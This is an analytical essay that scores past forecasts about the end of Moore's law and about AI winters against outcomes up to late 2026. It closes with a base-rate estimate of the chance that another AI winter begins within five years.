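A forecast needs an event and a date to be scored. For chips, the event could concern density, cost, speed or the number of transistors in a package. For AI, it could be a winter, a capability stall or a market correction, and a fall in share prices does not confirm a forecast of a winter. Many forecasters gave no date but wrote as if the event was close, and five years is a generous deadline for those forecasts. Their reasons should be scored separately, because a forecaster can correctly identify a weakness but misjudge its consequences.

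Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to judge. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI winter a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. If no winter comes, the first scores 0.0025 and the second 0.04. If a winter does come, they score 0.90 and 0.64. A single outcome is weak evidence about which of them judged the risk better.

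Any list of old forecasts is also biased, because if a trend is still continuing when the list is made, every forecast that it would have ended by then is wrong. *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross's 2016 report for The Economist, repeats a joke about these failed warnings by Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Some other forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. One that will stay true as long as anyone works on chips appears in Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, from 2012, where Intel's Mike Mayberry said that engineers had been modifying chip technology every five to seven years for four decades, with "no end in sight".

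The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson claims the most lopsided record, a personal score of 38 to 0 on Moore's law, in Chip History's *When the death of Moore’s Law was greatly exaggerated*. He doesn't list the 38 cases, so readers can't check them. In 1996, when many people took billion-dollar factories as a sign of the law's end, he and his father correctly argued in Scientific American that it would continue. Two decades later, factories cost ten times as much, and companies were still building them.

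But anyone who always predicts that Moore's law will continue will be right until it ends. Hutcheson has also used more than one definition of the law. His strict version requires density to double every two years while the cost of a given area of silicon rises by no more than 30%. His looser one adds energy efficiency and the growing value of networks. Under the strict version, his forecast would be wrong today, because density at TSMC has grown far more slowly than that since 2020.

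### Dated predictions about chips

Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) traces announcements of the end of optical lithography back to 1977. In the 1990s the worry shifted to money, and Byte's *Limits of computing* (1997) describes a growing belief that the price of new factories would halt progress before physics did. *Moore says Moore's Law to hit wall* (Kanellos, 1997) and TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007) report Moore's own doubts. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) reports a more exact prediction by Robert Colwell of DARPA, a former Intel chip designer. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* covers the 2022 dispute between the heads of Nvidia and Intel.

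| Year | Forecaster | Forecast and reason | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Lithography specialists | Light can't print much finer features | Wrong | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 1997 | Industry commentators | Factory costs will flatten the curve; no date | Wrong for at least a decade | Byte |
| 1997 | Gordon Moore | Progress may slow as features approach the size of atoms; no date | Too vague to score | Kanellos |
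| 2007 | Gordon Moore | A fundamental limit between 2017 and 2022 | Partly right: density growth slowed but did not stop | TechCentral.ie |
| 2013 | Robert Colwell, DARPA | Doubling every two years ends in 2020 at the earliest, perhaps 2022; atomic limits | Right | Merritt |
| 2016 | Linley Gwennap, analyst | Already over economically; costs are outrunning revenue | Disputed | Cross |
| 2016 | Greg Yeric, ARM | New designs and materials will last five or six years; then chips need something radical | Right about the slowdown | Cross |
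| 2016 | IRDS, the industry roadmap | Basic dimensions stop shrinking around 2024 | Too early | IRDS |
| 2022 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Dead | Right about density, probably about cost | Wikipedia |
| 2022 | Pat Gelsinger, Intel | Alive | Right only about transistors per package | Wikipedia |

Colwell's forecast is the best in the table. He defined Moore's law clearly, as a doubling of the transistors on the same piece of silicon every two years, and gave a narrow range of dates for its end. TSMC's N5 process, which entered production in 2020, was 1.8 times as dense as the generation before it, so the old pace had almost held until then. From N5 to N2, at the end of 2025, the advertised density gains multiply to roughly 1.9, whereas doubling every two years would have given more than five. Colwell was slightly wrong about the final process generation, since he expected progress to end at 7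 nanometres and it lasted one generation longer.

Moore's forecasts were also more accurate than his reputation for mistaken doubts suggests. In 2005 he predicted that chips would reach a fundamental limit in another 10 to 20 years, and in 2007 he said 10 to 15. Both ranges include the years when density growth declined. In *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006), he also wrote, correctly, that he could see the next four generations and no end in sight, though he could only see about a decade ahead.

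The roadmaps have been at times too cautious and at times too optimistic. For years the industry introduced new generations ahead of its roadmap's schedule. Marc Snir of Argonne National Laboratory, quoted by Cross, said that by 2016 the roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, and that promised techniques were arriving late or never. Its successor, the IRDS, then predicted the end of shrinking too early. It has also postponed one target, lines with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033. The delay could mean that shrinking has run into difficulties, or that other improvements have made it less urgent.

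Huang and Gelsinger were arguing about different quantities, and even a single engineer can mean more than one quantity by Moore's law. Mark Bohr of Intel said in Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* that the law "as it is commonly understood" had been dead for some time, but *Moore on Moore* quotes him as joking that its end is always ten years away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the end after fifty years. In *The End of Moore’s Law*, he expected it to open up opportunities for new kinds of computing, and AI chips fit that description fairly well.

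### Where the narrow forecasts came from

Intel made a good forecast and a bad one about heat within three years. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran its microprocessor research, plotted the power density of the company's chips against that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. The trend was unsustainable and did not continue. In April 2002 Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. According to Semiconductor Engineering, commercial processors in 2014 still ran at less than twice the 3.8 gigahertz of a chip from 2004. Bernie Meyerson of IBM recognised early in 2003 that Dennard scaling was ending, a year before Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor.

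Pollack and Meyerson predicted that one mechanism would fail, and they could measure how close it was to failing. Someone who predicts the end of all progress in computing has to assume that every replacement will fail too. Gelsinger extended a curve that had held for about 15 years and didn't account for what would make it bend.

Moore's 1975 forecast shows that a forecast's accuracy can depend on luck even when its analysis of causes is good. He expected the slowdown to start in about 1980 because he was counting on memory chips that Intel soon dropped. Without them, the slowdown began at once, and Moore has admitted that he would have been more accurate if he had known less. According to Semiconductor Digest, he was too pessimistic about the new pace, and the doubling time was closer to 18 months, but Chris Mack's figure for processors since the early 1970s is roughly two years.

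Moore also recalls a 1964 panel at which chip executives made forecasts. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted a wafer that cost $10 to process. Together, these forecasts imply that the world would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 to process. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles and Hogan turned out to be about right, allowing for inflation and larger wafers, but Haggerty had enormously underestimated demand, as forecasters of AI revenue later would.

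### An optimist's review of 2021

In late 2021, a writer argued in an essay on the forum LessWrong that AI had plenty of room to grow because chips could improve much further and companies could buy more of them. Four years later, the same writer graded the essay claim by claim, which few people do with a long technical forecast.

The essay was most wrong about density, for which it had presented a trend line with no sign of slowing. In late 2025 the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. At the essay's rate of a doubling every two and a half years, they should have been about four times as dense as the M1. The writer saw a "stark lack of progress", though TSMC's N2 was about to increase density a little. In the review, the writer criticizes the essay's treatment of SRAM just as strongly. SRAM density was set to rise by just under 20% with the new generation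 from TSMC and Intel, or by only 10% according to TSMC's own comparison. The writer thought they should have seen how serious this obstacle was.

On other points the essay was too gloomy or backed the wrong technology:

- It had said that DRAM, the main memory of computers, was no longer improving. DRAM has in fact kept getting denser, at about a factor of two per decade.
- It listed many new kinds of memory that might take over. Most have gone quiet, and the best known, 3D XPoint, is dead. The writer concludes that having ten candidates helps less than one would think, and that the most boring solution usually wins.
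- It gave a lot of space to the chip Tesla was designing for its Dojo supercomputer, which failed. Other companies have connected chips into very large systems anyway, by smaller steps.

The essay had also claimed that AI performance would rise with the number of transistors. Designers filled chips with matrix units, and performance rose so much faster than transistor counts that the claim became impossible to test. Links between chips met or beat the essay's ambitious targets. The prediction that money could pay for far more computing than people were used to also proved correct.

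The essay was right that AI had room to grow, but partly for the wrong reason. It expected smaller transistors to contribute to the growth, which instead came from more spending, matrix units and faster links. Readers who rejected the essay because they doubted Moore's law would have been wrong about AI, even though their doubts about chips were correct.

In a forecast from the discussion that is still open, a reader gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do a hundred times as many. The essay's writer was more pessimistic. The gain by late 2025 was around 2.9-fold, which extrapolates to about eightfold by 2028.

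### Winter warnings before ChatGPT

The most widely read warning of the last decade was a blog post from May 2018, *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018). Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, argued that image-recognition networks had stopped improving much even with 100 times the computing power of AlexNet, and that game-playing systems needed simulated data that the real world doesn't supply. He took a drop in the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's tweets, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3, as a sign of fading enthusiasm. His main evidence was self-driving cars. Two months earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

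Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, impossible to time but almost certain to come eventually. A forecast with no date can't be proven wrong. But he also thought the winter was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later", and five years later ChatGPT had set off the largest boom in the history of the field. The closest the field came to a winter in between was in 2022, when private investment in AI fell by about 27%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Funding had recovered by 2024.

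Piekniewski was right about self-driving cars, at least for several years. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, and that General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Piekniewski's follow-up that October, *AI winter* (2018), reported that GM was missing its targets and that Waymo's test cars struggled to merge onto freeways. He doubted that Waymo was anywhere near a serious service. The industry has grown since then, although the unusual cases he worried about remain a problem. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, but that month California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

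His judgments about research fared worse. In the follow-up he wrote that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game, but three days later he added that OpenAI had solved it. He called the idea of training software instead of writing it "nonsense" and expected it to fail as the Fifth Generation project had. To his credit, he reviewed his claims in public after six months and corrected readers who thought he had said the hype was already declining.

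Leading researchers also expressed doubts at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thought that deep learning was poorly suited to many of the remaining problems. Yoshua Bengio said that machines learned in a very narrow way and needed much more data than people do. Neither predicted a winter, though Mind Matters (2019) took their remarks as an admission that "the end is near". In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks from a few written examples. The complaint about narrowness was soon out of date, but machines still need much more data than people do.

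*AI Winter Sets In*, from about the same time, discussed the fear that DeepMind's $570 million cost to its parent company might scare off investors. It found little sign of a winter, because AI was already bringing in significant revenue and researchers were working on the known weaknesses of deep learning. This forecast was the better one, and its reasoning also holds up.

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it understands anything, and that larger models were already struggling with truthfulness and common sense. He suspected that returns were diminishing and recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not give a date for a winter. As a forecast that capabilities would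 stall, the article failed within about a year, when GPT-4 appeared. Marcus was right that models would keep making up facts. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also give some support to his case for combined systems, since neural networks found the arguments and Lean, a rule-based program, checked them.

### Winter warnings since ChatGPT

In early 2023, William Eden expected the world's available computing power to grow by no more than another factor of 100. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power of the AI chips sold grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each year since, or about 94-fold in four years (6 × 2.5³). That is already close to his limit, and sales are still growing. He was also wrong that computing had stopped getting steadily cheaper. His point about reliability has held up better, since the tasks models can complete dependably are still much shorter than those they complete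 half the time.

The 2023 essay that answered him put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, so its main forecast can't be judged yet. Its smaller forecasts had mixed results. It predicted that running a model like GPT-3.5 would cost no more than a web search within three to six years. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen at least fivefold a year, which would close the gap in about a year. It also predicted that ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable by early 2025. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but a loss in the third. A product can make money while its developer loses money on research, so the forecast may have been wrong or only ambiguous.

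In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were having trouble improving their models. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. The reports were probably accurate about pretraining at the time, but many readers wrongly concluded that AI as a whole was stalling. The first reasoning models had appeared two months earlier, and the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen faster than before.

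OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 drew a similar reaction. Many people had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4, but GPT-5 was a smaller improvement over models that were only months old. Their disappointment was reasonable but a poor guide to the trend. GPT-5 set a record of 150 on the index, and by the following April the record was 162. Narayanan and Kapoor are often counted among the sceptics, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they warned that readers whom GPT-5 had pushed towards their view might have misunderstood that view. They expect AI to change society slowly, and one model launch has little bearing on that.

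An AI winter is less likely in any one year than the number of warnings suggests, but the failure of those warnings does not prove that the risk is small. If a winter had a 3% chance of starting each year, there would be a 78% chance of no winter in the eight years from 2018.

### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. His conclusion is the title of Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have corrected for this.

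| Measure | Forecast | Forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
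| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | About $65 billion |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI developers | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Todd | Open; may be too high |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years early. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt,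 the former head of Google, predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores move. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb suddenly after years of apparent failure.

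Todd's review deserves some caution because he graded his own forecasts, only five of which were formal. Two of those five were wrong, both too low. Most of the items in the review are benchmarks, and progress on benchmarks tends to run ahead of practical usefulness. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027* predicted too little revenue but too fast a pace overall, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

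Other reviews found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%. The only serious miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One forecaster who graded their own predictions for 2025 had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. For 2026 they predicted a record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, and models had passed both by November.

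Forecasts for 2025 may have done well because they covered a shorter period, so the new trend had less time to diverge from the old one. The forecasters' errors are correlated because nearly all of them were looking at the same two trend lines. A slowdown in 2027 would make many of today's forecasters wrong at once, in the opposite direction.

### Surveys, bets and forecasting questions

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. AI could fall well short of general intelligence and still earn enough to keep its investors, so this result is not a forecast of a winter, though writers have used it as evidence for one. The survey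 also gave no deadline, and it is unclear whether reasoning models count as a scaled-up version of the approaches of early 2025.

Remmelt's bet on a crash by the end of 2026 has less than a month to run, and he has almost certainly lost. He needed two of three conditions to hold, and two of them are nowhere near being met. One required Anthropic to earn less in a year than it now earns in about two days. For the other, Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales were more than 12 times the bet's threshold. At odds of five to one, betting on a crash made sense only for someone who thought its probability was more than one in six.

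RAND drafted a question on whether the AI bubble would burst before the midterm elections of November 2026, with a 30% fall in AI-related shares as the threshold. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November combined, so the answer is probably no, though it would have been much closer with a deadline a month or two later. Paul Krugman's prediction that developers will not carry out their building plans has no deadline and remains open. Epoch AI's forecast that graphics chips will level off between 2027 and 2035 also remains open.

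Forecasts about Moore's law have shifted with the general mood. At the end of 2019, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 58% chance that the law would end by 2025. In March 2023, the essay on AI winters put the chance at no more than a few per cent. If the law is judged by transistor density, the 2019 forecast was closer to the truth.

### A base rate for the next winter

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past periods, and it gives a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of AI. Researchers founded the field in 1956, and by the usual count winters began twice in the 70 years since, in the mid-1970s and in 1987. If winters start at random at a constant rate, the probability of at least one over the next t years is

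P = 1 − e^(−2t/70)

If AI winters continue at their historical rate of two in 70 years, the chance of another within five years is 13.3%, or 13.5% if each year is treated as a separate draw. Over the roughly seven years that the 2023 essay covered, the chance is 18%, more than three times the essay's 5%. The lower estimate may be justified, since today's systems have far more paying users than expert systems did, but it needs support beyond the count of past winters.

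The count itself is very uncertain:

| Assumption | Probability of a winter starting within five years |
|---|---|
| Two onsets in 70 years | 13% |
| One onset, because the 1970s were not a general winter | 7% |
| Three onsets, counting machine translation in 1966 separately | 19% |
| Two onsets, leaving out about 12 years already spent in winter | 16% |
| Two onsets, with a 95% range for the underlying rate | 2% to 40% |

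The last row matters most because two winters are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every few centuries to one every decade, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a winter.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Winters follow booms, so a quiet year such as 2003 carried little risk and a year of record borrowing carries more. Counting booms instead of years would give a better base rate, but there are only two or three cases, and people disagree about one of them. Both old winters also began when a few government agencies withdrew funding, whereas AI now depends on private capital. The railway and telecoms booms, which both ended in crashes, may be closer comparisons. A forecaster who starts from 13% therefore has good reasons to raise or lower that figure substantially.
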